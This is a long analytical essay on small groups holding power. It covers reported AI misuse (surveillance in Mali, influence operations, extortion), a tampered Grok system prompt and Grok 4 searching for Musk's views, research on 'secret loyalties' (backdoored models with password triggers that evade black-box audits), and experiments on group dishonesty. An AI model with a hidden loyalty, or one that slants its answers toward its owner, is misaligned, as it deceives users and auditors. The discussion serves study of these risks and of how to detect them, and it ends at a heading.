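The two operators with the most ambitious projects were working for governments. In cases like these, AI reduces the number of people a government needs to trust. The consultant in Mali did the job of an engineering department, but the resulting power belonged to the intelligence service. A programmer without such a client would have had no telephone networks to connect the system to. The consultant designed it to get around a legal requirement for court orders, and a team of engineers might have included someone who objected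 or told a journalist. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups has also shrunk, from many teams of analysts to a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month.

### Plenty of content, few readers

Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. It rated the Kenyan operation Category One and those in Bangladesh and the UAE Category Three. It placed in Category Four an operator in the Central African Republic whose pro-Russian material aired daily on an FM radio station. The operator used Claude to write the scripts, but the station already had listeners.

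A French advertising agency used a single Claude account to run some 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified got little response. An earlier commercial service ran 100 invented personas that engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts on Facebook and X, according to The Hacker News (2025). A reply to a real person's post counts as engagement even if that person ignores it, so this figure doesn't show how many people responded. Claude decided when the personas should comment on, like or share a post (Anthropic, 2025).

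OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, found much the same in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Some AI-written posts had tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch had almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seems to have mattered more than the use of AI, so a person who can now write as much as a newsroom still has to find readers.

The lone operators with the clearest effects were the extortionist and the activist, which may be because hacking doesn't need an audience. Google reports that an attacker had a working exploit for a software flaw unknown to the software's makers, and believes AI helped develop the exploit. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit. Google calls the attacker a "threat actor", which can mean a person or a group, so the case may not involve a lone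 individual.

### The AI company as a witness

In terms of the leak model, someone who replaces human helpers with a commercial AI model lowers the risk of leaks, because fewer people know the plan, but raises the risk of outside discovery, because the company that runs the model may notice. Anthropic says it can sometimes spot an influence operation while the people behind it are still planning, before anything appears on social media.

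In OpenAI's most revealing case, one ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to edit status reports on what the reports called "cyber special operations". The reports described a campaign against critics of the Chinese government that involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. This was the kind of accidental leak Grimes had in mind, by one of several hundred people who knew the secret. ChatGPT had refused to help the same user plan an operation against Japan's prime minister, but later reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help.

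Another reason refusals offer limited protection is that an AI model, like a person, can unknowingly help with a harmful plan. Anthropic says Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but that its safeguards worked less well when each request looked harmless by itself.

A ban may not achieve much. The developer of one service that Anthropic cut off in May 2026 had access again within days. The surveillance system in Mali runs on models installed on local computers, so banning the consultant did not stop it. No AI company monitors people who rely entirely on local models, although victims and investigators can still find the results.

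### How much the companies' reports can show

The missing-cases problem fully applies to these reports. Anthropic also chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and novel, and says they are not typical. In a broader study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out for how they coordinated the work, and no longer for their technical skill. That may be true of the users it caught, but more skilful users may have been better at avoiding a ban.

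The reports, like the figures for recent American spies, are too recent to provide much evidence about long-lasting secrets. Anthropic stopped the activity in the 2026 cases over a period of about eight months.

Even the number of people involved is uncertain. Anthropic calls the operators in Kenya and Bangladesh single actors, but elsewhere in the same accounts it refers to "the people behind" one and "the actors" behind the other. The reach of influence operations is even harder to determine, because Anthropic can't see what happens to content after it leaves its platform. A Turkish firm's software showed millions of views for one Malaysian politician's account, which Anthropic could not verify. Anthropic also describes the UAE operation inconsistently. It says in one place that ghost-written testimony was delivered at a live session of the UN Human Rights Council, and in another that it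 can't confirm the testimony reached its intended audience.

Nobody knows what the same people would have done without AI. Anthropic judged that a year earlier their campaigns would have required many skilled operators. This is plausible, given how many victims they handled at once, but criminals were extorting organisations long before these models existed. The companies gain from looking vigilant and from having their products seem powerful, but reports of misuse can also embarrass them, so it is hard to say which way their reports are biased. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) has some evidence from outside Google's own chatbot, because it also draws on investigations of break-ins by Google's security firm, Mandiant.

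The evidence shows that one person with a commercial AI model can harm many organisations within weeks. It includes no case of a lone outsider gaining lasting influence over a government or a large population. An extortion case is also poor evidence about whether someone could stay hidden, because an extortionist gets paid only if the victims learn of the scheme.

### Two incidents with Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions from users of X. Like other chatbots, it follows a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company writes and the model receives with each user's question. Whoever edits these instructions can change the answers given to everyone.

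At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered xAI's chatbot, Grok. For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said that the change was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process.

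xAI did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish its system prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, according to SpaceDaily, which also notes that Musk had accused South African leaders of pushing for a genocide of white people. His views don't show who made the change. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, The Decoder (2025) reports, so its review process had apparently failed twice in about three months. If the company's account is right, one employee briefly took control of what a widely used chatbot said about a political subject.

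The second incident began with the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025. Two days later, Willison's *Grok* (2025) described asking the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before replying. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist who first documented the behaviour, found that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) found that the model also looked up Musk when asked whether humans should colonise Mars.

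xAI said that nobody had intended this. When users asked Grok what it thought, the model inferred that its answer should match the views of xAI or Musk, and went looking for them. By 15 July the company had changed the system prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), and it promised a fix to the underlying model. The Decoder had already reported that Grok had no official instruction to follow Musk.

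The explanation is plausible, because anyone who wanted to spread Musk's opinions secretly would probably not have let users watch the model search for them. But outsiders can't fully check it, since the system prompt reveals little about how xAI trained the model. By Dahl's definition, Musk had power over Grok's users if his posts changed what they did, whether or not anyone planned it. The citations alone show that Grok searched for his opinions, but not that Grok or its users adopted them.

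### What a subtler change might have escaped

Users noticed the first problem within hours and the second within two days, but both were easy to see. Grok talked about South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, and it listed its searches for Musk's posts on the screen. If someone had instead made its answers about one politician slightly more favorable, no single answer would have looked strange. People would have had to compare many answers about several politicians to find the pattern.

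Published system prompts help only if the company publishes everything it uses, and they do not show a slant that comes from training. Outsiders can sometimes measure such a slant, as Gauthier and colleagues did with X's feed, but they cannot prove that anyone intended it.

Customers may not notice when a company replaces the entire model. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Moonshot AI secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. Anthropic could detect this because the requests reached its own systems. This is an accusation against a competitor, and it concerns a company rather than an individual. If it is accurate, many people unknowingly used a different AI system from the one they had chosen.

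### Secret loyalties

Building a bias into the model itself would be a more durable way to steer an AI system than changing its system prompt, which is easy to reverse. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor without this being disclosed to its operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the principal, might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. The loyalty must also be deliberate, according to the summary of the paper in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, so a bias toward someone that a model picks up by accident does not count.

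Secret loyalties differ in how wide their trigger is. A model with a narrow trigger behaves normally until it receives a particular signal, such as a password, while one with the widest trigger looks for chances to help the principal in every conversation. Secret loyalties also differ in the range of actions the model may take, from a single fixed response to whatever it judges would help most.

The breadth of a model's trigger and the range of its actions are independent. A model that recommends one company's product whenever someone asks about shopping has a fairly wide trigger and a very narrow range of actions. A model that does whatever its principal wants, but only after receiving a password, has a narrow trigger and a wide range of actions. A chief executive trying to seize power with loyal AI systems would probably need a wide range of actions, because nobody can write down in advance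 everything a coup would require.

Neither Grok incident meets the definition on the public evidence. In May someone acted deliberately, but no one has established that the change served a particular principal's interests. In July there was an obvious candidate for the principal, but xAI says the behaviour was unintended. Kwon and colleagues do cite a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views, as a sign that the threat deserves attention. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a deliberate secret loyalty in a deployed system.

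*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes small test models built to be loyal to a politician. Ordinary questioning did not reveal this loyalty, but checking the training data did. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that none exist, especially for companies that don't let outsiders examine their training data.

Kwon and colleagues are more hopeful about detection, because a secret loyalty has to favour someone in particular. Testers can ask a model about the person they suspect it favours and about similar people, then compare how it treats them. This would work best when many situations trigger the loyalty, since testers would have many chances to see it. It is much less likely to expose a model that waits for a password, and testers also have to guess whose interests to test for. The May incident shows that one person may be able to get past the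 review of a system prompt, but it is not evidence that one person could secretly alter a model's training, which may involve many more colleagues and leave more records.

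## Theories of why small groups go wrong

Colleagues protect outsiders from a harmful plan only if they are willing to object to it. When everyone in a small group agrees on the plan, those best placed to notice the harm are also causing it. Some theories of how this happens assume selfish or corrupt members, while others apply even when everyone means well.

### Well-meaning people who can act alone

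If any one of several people can take an action alone, and each honestly tries to judge whether it would do good, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. A harmful act is then more likely than if one person were in charge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse and illustrates it with the case of Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner. In 1859 Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

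In their model, an act has a true value V*, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Each judge sees V* plus a random error drawn from a distribution F, and approves if the total is above zero. One judge wrongly approves a harmful act with probability

p = 1 − F(−V*).

If any of N independent judges may act alone, the chance that the act happens is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

This is the formula Grimes used for leaks, with an over-optimistic judge in place of the person who talks.

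Suppose the act is worth −1 and each judge's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A judge approves only if their error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The table shows how often the act goes ahead under different rules.

| Number of judges | Any one may act | A majority must agree | A majority must agree, but all copy one leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
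| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% | 16% |
| 9 | 79% | 0.7% | 16% |

When any member of a group may act alone, the highest estimate determines the outcome, and the highest of nine estimates is usually further above the truth than the highest of three. Under majority rule, the middle estimate determines the outcome, and it becomes more accurate as the group grows. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved a version of this for juries. Adding members therefore helps or harms depending on the rule, and makes no difference if they all copy the same person.

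Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position hold a vote, defer to an existing law or institution, or act only when they expect a larger benefit. If four people each act only when their estimate of the act's value is above 1 instead of above zero, the chance of the harmful act falls from 50% to 9%. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

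*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* raises a serious objection to this deference, arguing that acting alone has mostly been a good thing. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the historical record might favour people who acted alone, but they point out that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that if people in the past were too obedient for other reasons, the curse may have helped to correct for that. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that agents who allow for their own fallibility can largely avoid the curse.

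The objection matters for small groups with dangerous capabilities because the member who acts alone may be a whistleblower. A habit of deferring to the majority would restrain someone who wants to release a virus, but it would also silence someone who wants to tell a regulator that the group has made one. Telling a regulator still lets others decide what happens next, so the member has less reason to defer to the group.

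### Members who gain while others pay

The judges in this model care about everyone. Suppose instead that an act brings the members of a group a benefit of 1 and costs outsiders 2, so that its total value is still −1. Members who count only their own benefit will estimate its value at around +1. Each approves it 84% of the time, and a majority of five approves it 97% of the time. Condorcet's result requires each judge to be more likely right than wrong. Here self-interest makes each member more likely to be wrong, so a majority vote increases the chance of the harmful act, and adding members who share the gain increases it further.

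The small winning coalitions described in selectorate theory pose the same problem in government. Self-interest also raises the question of who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case in which two of the three parties able to act favour doing so, while almost all of the millions affected oppose it. They leave open whether everyone affected should have a say, although a vote among only the three would not help the millions.

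Economic ties work differently, because a member may correctly judge that a plan is bad and still support it to keep a salary or protect the value of shares. Suppose two members of a group of five always vote with the person who pays them, and that person wants the plan. It then passes if even one of the other three misjudges it. The risk that the group approves the plan rises from 3% to 40%, whether or not the two privately oppose it.

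Weber (1922) argued in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* that the bond between a chief and his staff is relatively unstable if it rests only on material interest. Normally, affection, shared ideals and a belief that the chief has a right to command also hold them together. If he was right, paying people to keep a secret works most reliably when they also believe in what they are doing.

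### Followers who stop judging for themselves

Charismatic leaders can keep people loyal without paying them. Weber defined charisma as a quality that leads others to treat someone as having exceptional or even superhuman powers. For him, it depends on how followers regard the leader, and he applied the term to prophets, war heroes and possible swindlers alike. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) interprets Weber as saying that charismatic authority comes more from the followers' recognition than from the leader's magnetism.

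Followers of a charismatic leader regard recognising him as a duty, so they see doubting his decisions as a moral failing. A purely charismatic group also has no formal rules, fixed areas of responsibility or career ladder. The leader picks followers for their own charisma, not their training, and intervenes wherever he likes. Nobody has the job of checking his plans, and there is no procedure for overruling them. Such a group lacks the committees with fixed rules that, according to Svolik, help a dictator's allies notice a grab for power.

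A few followers can undo the protection that numbers give. If one member of a group of five always copies the leader, the group makes as many mistakes as three independent judges would, and the harmful act goes ahead 7% of the time. If two members copy the leader, the leader always has a majority, and the risk returns to 16% however carefully the other two think.

Copying a leader would be sensible if the leader were a much better judge. Someone whose errors had half the usual standard deviation would approve the harmful act only 2% of the time, slightly less often than a majority of five ordinary judges. But Weber's account does not connect charisma with good judgement about the decision at hand. The main test of a charismatic leader is success. A leader who fails for long enough, especially one who no longer benefits the followers, is likely to lose authority. Chinese emperors, for example,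 had to do public penance even for droughts. This test comes too late to prevent an irreversible act, and it measures benefits to followers, who may be doing well at other people's expense.

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory of groupthink in 1971. He thought that members of close-knit groups can want agreement so much that they stop examining their plans critically, and that this can happen without an exceptional leader. His examples included the American failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor and the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs.

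*Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) describes the causal chain Janis proposed. The group must be cohesive and must also have faults such as isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a favourite option, no methodical way of reaching decisions, or members from similar backgrounds. Stress adds to the danger, especially when members see little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's. Members come to feel invulnerable and morally right, keep their doubts to themselves and mistake one another's silence for agreement. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the rest. The group then considers few alternatives, makes little use of experts and has no plan for failure.

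Janis's full theory of groupthink has little support. Aldag reports that a study in 2000 tested 23 of its predictions and confirmed two, while seven results were significant in the opposite direction. Other researchers found more dissent and less self-censorship in cohesive groups, perhaps because people who trust each other feel safer disagreeing. Janis also based the theory on case studies of famous fiascos, so his sample was biased towards failure.

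Some parts of groupthink theory have held up better. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), which builds on a study of 19 Cold War crises, identified five conditions behind groups' errors in handling information, including the lack of methodical procedures and of a tradition of impartial leadership. So there is more reason to worry about a leader who announces a preference at the start of a meeting than about a group whose members like one another.

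### How a group's views harden

Even people who start with independent opinions may not keep them once they start talking. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes how groups tend, after discussion, to hold a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards. Psychologists first noticed this pattern in experiments on risk-taking.

He gives two explanations, both with strong support. The first is that people compare themselves with others. Someone who wants to seem reasonably bold may find that the rest of the group is bolder, and move to keep up. The second is that a group that leans one way knows more arguments for that side. For example, six people who mildly favour a plan might each know two reasons for it that nobody else has thought of, while all six know the same one reason against it. After an honest discussion, everyone has heard twelve reasons for the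 plan and one against, so they are very likely to become more confident.

Polarisation explains how a group's slight preference for a dangerous plan could become a firm commitment. It can't explain by itself why groups do harm, because a cautious group becomes more cautious in the same way. A sense of common fate and the presence of a rival group both strengthen the effect, and a small group racing competitors has both. But Sunstein notes that groups drawn equally from two opposing sides tend to move towards the middle, so the effect depends on who belongs to the group.

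A group can become more extreme when its doubters leave. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) compares a shaken cult to a cloud of atoms that cools as the fastest ones escape. When a prophecy fails, the more sceptical members leave first, and those who remain are on average more fanatical. Suppose six people rate their support for a plan at 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, an average of 6. If the two most doubtful leave, the average rises to 7.5 although nobody has changed their mind. The remaining four will then hear fewer objections, so polarisation can increase their support further.

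Yudkowsky relies on anecdotes, such as the followers who stayed with the novelist Ayn Rand after a scandal and reportedly became more fanatical. An older explanation is that people who have given up a great deal for a belief can't bear to admit they were wrong. A researcher would have to follow individual members to tell the two explanations apart. If departures were the cause, the group's average fanaticism would rise while each person's view stayed the same.

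The economist Albert Hirschman noticed a related problem while studying the Nigerian railways. The businesses most likely to complain about bad service switched to trucks, and the managers, who had government subsidies, cared little about the lost revenue. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, he thought public schools could suffer in the same way when the parents who care most about quality take their children out. Even a resignation in protest can therefore harm a group, because the group loses the person most likely to object next time.

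Some would-be dissenters never join the group. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think a project is a bad idea may never develop the ability to carry it out. The people who can build a dangerous technology are then mostly those who thought it worth building, so a vote among them leans towards going ahead even if nobody has resigned or been bullied into silence.

### Why large organisations also have few judges

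Large organisations can have these problems too. Robert Michels, a protégé of Weber's, studied the German Social Democratic Party and summarised his findings as "Who says organization, says oligarchy." He concluded in 1911 that organisations come to be run by a few people even when they set out to be democratic.

In *Oligarchy*, Michels describes a process that starts when an organization has thousands of members, who can't all meet for every decision and so appoint delegates. At first the members keep tight control. The early leagues of Italian farm workers required four-fifths of the votes to elect a chief, and he could not negotiate over wages without a document signed by every member. But as the work becomes more complicated, the delegates need expert knowledge. They become salaried professionals and stay in office for years, while the members see only summary reports and no longer have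 any real control.

Drochon's *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* lists what then keeps the leaders in place. They know things that the members do not, run the party's newspapers and are practised speakers. They also live off the party, which leads them to put its survival above its aims. Michels used this economic dependence to explain why Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the First World War, even though their principles seemed to require them to. The parties depended on the nation states that were fighting the war.

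"Law" is too strong a word for Michels's theory. Drochon reports that Weber told Michels that leaders' interests need not conflict with their members', and that organised power can be revolutionary as well as conservative. Michels had also worked mainly in Marburg, where many party members were printers who deferred to university men like him, while workers in the big cities were more defiant. His theory explains how a few people come to control a large organisation, so that a party with a million members may rely on the judgment of only five. It does not explain why those few would misuse their control, since Michels thought that party leaders generally meant well.

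### The case for small groups

The most obvious advantage of small groups is speed. Michels explained oligarchy partly by arguing that democratic decisions take too long for a party that has to react to events. A few people who know each other's work also spend less time explaining it. Yudkowsky cites the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought that scientists make real progress only once they stop trying to make their work accessible to outsiders. But speed matters most in emergencies, and many dangerous decisions, such as whether to build a weapon at all, can wait for a second opinion.

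The need to keep dangerous knowledge secret is a stronger argument, and it follows from the unilateralist's curse. If each person who knows how to make a dangerous virus has a 1% chance per year of releasing the method, the yearly risk is about 5% with five people and 39% with fifty. Consulting everyone may also be self-defeating, because sharing the information can be the act in dispute. The argument's weakness is that secrecy also keeps out people who might have objected. Outsiders can sometimes judge a decision without the secret being published. After two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such risks and seek outside advice.

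Responsibility is also clearer in a small group. If one named person approves a dangerous experiment, they can't later claim they thought someone else was checking it, whereas forty committee members can all blame the committee. This is a good reason to give a decision to a few people, but only if in practice they have to justify it to someone else, because a person is not responsible in any useful sense if no one can remove or punish them.

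The argument about racing is that rival groups have a reason to skip checks if they fear a competitor will act first. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell no one. After war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and this set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. If only one group held a technology, nobody would have to guess what rivals were doing.

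However, having fewer groups does not have to mean having fewer people in each. If five separate groups can each take the harmful act, and each decides by a majority of five independent members, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 15%. That is almost as bad as one person deciding alone, even though 25 people are involved. A single group of five has a risk of 3%, and a single group of nine less than 1%. By this calculation, it is safer to have few groups with many independent judges in each. But this assumes that the judges care about everyone. Concentrating a capability in a single group reduces racing but makes self-interest much more dangerous, because a group that serves only itself has no rival to restrain it.

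### When another member helps

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes theorems in which a limited and possibly small group does best, whereas Condorcet's theorem suggests that more judges are always better. The usual reason is that members rely on some of the same information. *The wisdom of stalemates* models a group in which each member votes either on a private clue, with probability q, or on a clue that everyone shares. Suppose the private clues are right with probability r. When the shared clue is wrong, a member votes correctly only by using a private clue that is right, which has a probability of q × r. If this is below one half, a large group will almost always decide wrongly when the shared clue is wrong. With private clues that are right 60% of the time, members would have to use them more than 83% of the time to prevent this.

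In these conditions, adding members at first improves a group's decisions, because their private errors cancel out, but later worsens them, because the shared clue increasingly determines the outcome. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* describes the same pattern in models of animal groups. The shared clue could also be a charismatic leader's opinion or a forecast that the whole staff has read. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making* reports a simulation of groups of 1 to 100 members, in which larger groups were more accurate when their members reasoned differently, but size made no difference when all the members reasoned identically from the same information.

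*The wisdom of stalemates* also reports that groups were more accurate when they exchanged opinions until they reached a consensus than when they only counted their first votes, especially if they shared information. This fits poorly with Janis's theory, since it suggests that seeking agreement can improve a decision, at least among simulated members, who have no salary to protect or leader to please.

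Neither independence nor a minority of outside votes is enough to restrain a self-interested group. The five members approve a harmful act 97% of the time because others bear the cost. Adding two independent outsiders who count everyone's costs, and requiring four votes out of seven, lowers the approval rate only to 86%. Giving just one such outsider a veto lowers it to 15%.

Vetoes, though, create the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because they let the most pessimistic judge decide. In the United Nations Security Council, for example, any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. If an act is worth +1 and five well-meaning judges must all agree to it, they approve it only 42% of the time, compared with 97% under majority rule. Blocking so many good acts is a serious drawback for everyday decisions, but it may be worth accepting for the few acts that could do irreversible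 harm to people outside the group.

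## Experiments on power, dishonesty and group judgement

Researchers can test some of the theories about small groups on volunteers, by giving people power at random or by giving groups and individuals the same temptation. The stakes are usually only a few dollars, but the researchers know that people got power by chance, which is hardly ever true in a government or a company.

### Whether power makes people act worse

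Powerful people may behave badly because power changed them, or because people who behave badly are more likely to get power. To separate these explanations, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues picked leaders at random in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. They appointed 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school and let each divide money between themselves and anonymous followers in the same room.

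By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could accept this, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, in which they gained 150 points and followers lost 180. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose an option that increased the leader's points but reduced the total.

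| | Three options | Four options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The chance doubled between the least and the most powerful leaders. But the fourth option also tripled the most a leader could gain, so leaders who had it had more temptation as well as more power. The followers' total loss was the same however many there were, so three followers lost 20 points each where one would have lost 60. Spreading the loss may have made the money easier to take. Real power often has the same features. A finance minister, for example, can take a little from each of millions of people. But the result doesn't show that power changes anyone's character.

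A second experiment followed 168 leaders over 15 rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants voted on what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% chose the selfish option. After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers, and after ten rounds they also received the fourth option. Among leaders who had not voted for the selfish option, 47% of those without extra power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with extra power.

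The extra followers alone made little difference. The estimated chance that a leader chose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when the followers were added, an increase that could be due to chance, and then to 39% when the fourth option was added. What leaders could take seems to have mattered more than how many people they commanded.

Leaders who scored high on a questionnaire about honesty took less at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. If that is right, an organisation can't rely on choosing honest leaders and must also limit what they can do. The effect of power was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. The testosterone finding is weaker evidence because the researchers could only measure the hormone, not assign it.

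Many earlier experiments only asked people to imagine having power or to remember a time when they had it. Participants can often guess what the researcher expects, and imagining power may not feel much like having it. The Swiss experiments avoid that problem by giving leaders real money to divide, up to $98 each in the second experiment.

### Whether dishonest people seek power

Experiments that assign power at random can't show who would have wanted it. Two studies of students choosing careers come closer to showing this, but they found opposite results.

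In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report each result, with higher numbers earning more. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but 34% reported totals that honest reporting would exceed less than 1% of the time. Students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job.

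To test whether lying about dice predicts real corruption, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses. Hanna and a co-author had checked these nurses' attendance at random over two years for an earlier experiment. Nurses who reported more points than the median were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent. Answers to direct questions about attitudes to bribery predicted neither the nurses' absences nor their dice scores, perhaps because people can see what answer is wanted.

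Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2015), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, ran a similar test on 862 students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen. Each student silently guessed the result of a die roll, saw the roll, and then reported the guess, winning money if the two matched. They did this 40 times. If a student cheats on a share c of the rolls and reports honestly on the rest, the chance of reporting a win is 1/6 + (5/6)c. The cheating rate of someone who reports Y wins is therefore

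c = (6/5) × (Y/40 − 1/6).

An honest student would report about seven wins, and one who reported 20 would have an estimated cheating rate of 40%. Between 14% and 17% of the students hardly cheated, while 17% to 23% cheated almost every time. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36% of the time, while the others cheated 46% of the time.

Pay probably explains part of the difference between the two countries. Danish public jobs pay less than private ones, and the students who cared most about wages were both more dishonest and less interested in public service. When Barfort and colleagues asked the students to choose between jobs with different pay, higher public wages attracted more of the dishonest students. In India, officials can add to their salaries by taking bribes, so public service may appeal to dishonest people who care about money.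 If so, raising officials' pay, a common proposal for reducing bribery, could also attract more people who cheat.

Neither study measured a desire for power. A government clerk may have little power, and a Danish student who prefers banking or lobbying may hope for a lot of it. The results fit better with the idea that dishonest people go where they expect to make money than with the idea that they seek to rule. They also come from students' stated preferences, not the careers they later had.

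### Whether groups cheat more than individuals

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, put German participants in pairs. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw this report and then did the same. If the reported numbers matched, each player received that many euros; otherwise, they got nothing. Each pair played 20 times. Other participants played both roles alone, and in some pairs the second player was paid differently.

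| Who reported the rolls | Share of matching reports |
| --- | --- |
| Expected if everyone were honest | 16.7% |
| Pair, second player always gets €1 | 41.5% |
| One person in both roles | 55% |
| Pair, second player gets €1 for any match | 61% |
| Pair, both get the number they report | 81.5% |

Half of the second players in the equally paid pairs reported a match every time. All five whose partner reported only sixes did so, compared with five of the other 15, which suggests that they took their partner's obvious lying as an invitation to lie too. The experiment had only 20 pairs for each kind of payment, but Weisel and Shalvi found much the same levels of lying in Britain. In a replication, *The collaborative roots of corruption?* (2017), Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues emphasise that context matters.

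The second players on fixed pay are the most relevant to anyone designing oversight, because their pay, like a salary, didn't depend on the outcome. They gained nothing from a match and reported far fewer than second players who did, but still more than twice as many as honest players would have. Fixing the first player's pay instead reduced matches by about as much, although the second player still stood to gain, so people seem to lie partly for each other's benefit.

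In *I Lie?*, Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2016) studied how talking in a group affects lying. They showed 273 participants in Munich a video of a die roll and paid them according to the number they reported. The researchers knew which video each person had seen, so they could identify every lie. Everyone first reported alone, and between 31% and 41% lied. On the second roll, 61.5% of those who again worked alone lied. Others first discussed the roll in an anonymous online chat with two people who had seen the same video, and close to 90% of them lied.

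The chat had this effect even on people who had not lied before. In the 24 groups whose members had all reported the first roll correctly, more than three-quarters of the members lied about the second. Some of them had seen the best-paying number the first time and so had no reason to lie, which makes these groups look more honest at the start than they were.

Members mentioned arguments for lying in 40 of the 78 groups and arguments for honesty in 19. This fits Sunstein's explanation of why groups become more extreme. The discussions also changed how normal people thought lying was. Participants guessed what share of people in an earlier experiment had claimed the top payment. Their guesses rose by more than 30 percentage points after the chat, compared with 13 points among those who had worked alone. Lying was less common in groups where someone had argued for honesty, but members of those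 groups may have been more honest to begin with.

The effect of pay differed between the two experiments. Equal pay made the German pairs lie more, but the Munich groups lied about as often whether their members were paid equally or separately. Perhaps a shared reward matters only when people can't talk, because they then have no other way to know that a partner wants to cheat. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

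*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 123 experimental treatments, with 10,923 participants in total. On a scale where 0 means honest reporting and 100 means taking the most that lying could earn, the average treatment scored 36. So most groups lied, but they usually took less than they could have. Groups lied more when the rewards were larger and when the experiment took place in a laboratory rather than an everyday setting. They lied less when the lie harmed someone outside the group. When partners played repeatedly, each tended to lie more when the other did, and both lied more as the game went on.

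The analysis covers only groups, so its average of 36 can't be used to compare groups with individuals. The average also combines very different tasks, from die rolls to diners deciding whether to return extra change in a restaurant. In *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on their blog Data Colada, Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) argue that averages across dishonesty experiments are often meaningless, because even studies of private coin flips can differ greatly. The patterns that Leib and colleagues found within the data are more useful than the overall average.

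### Fabricated data and failed replications

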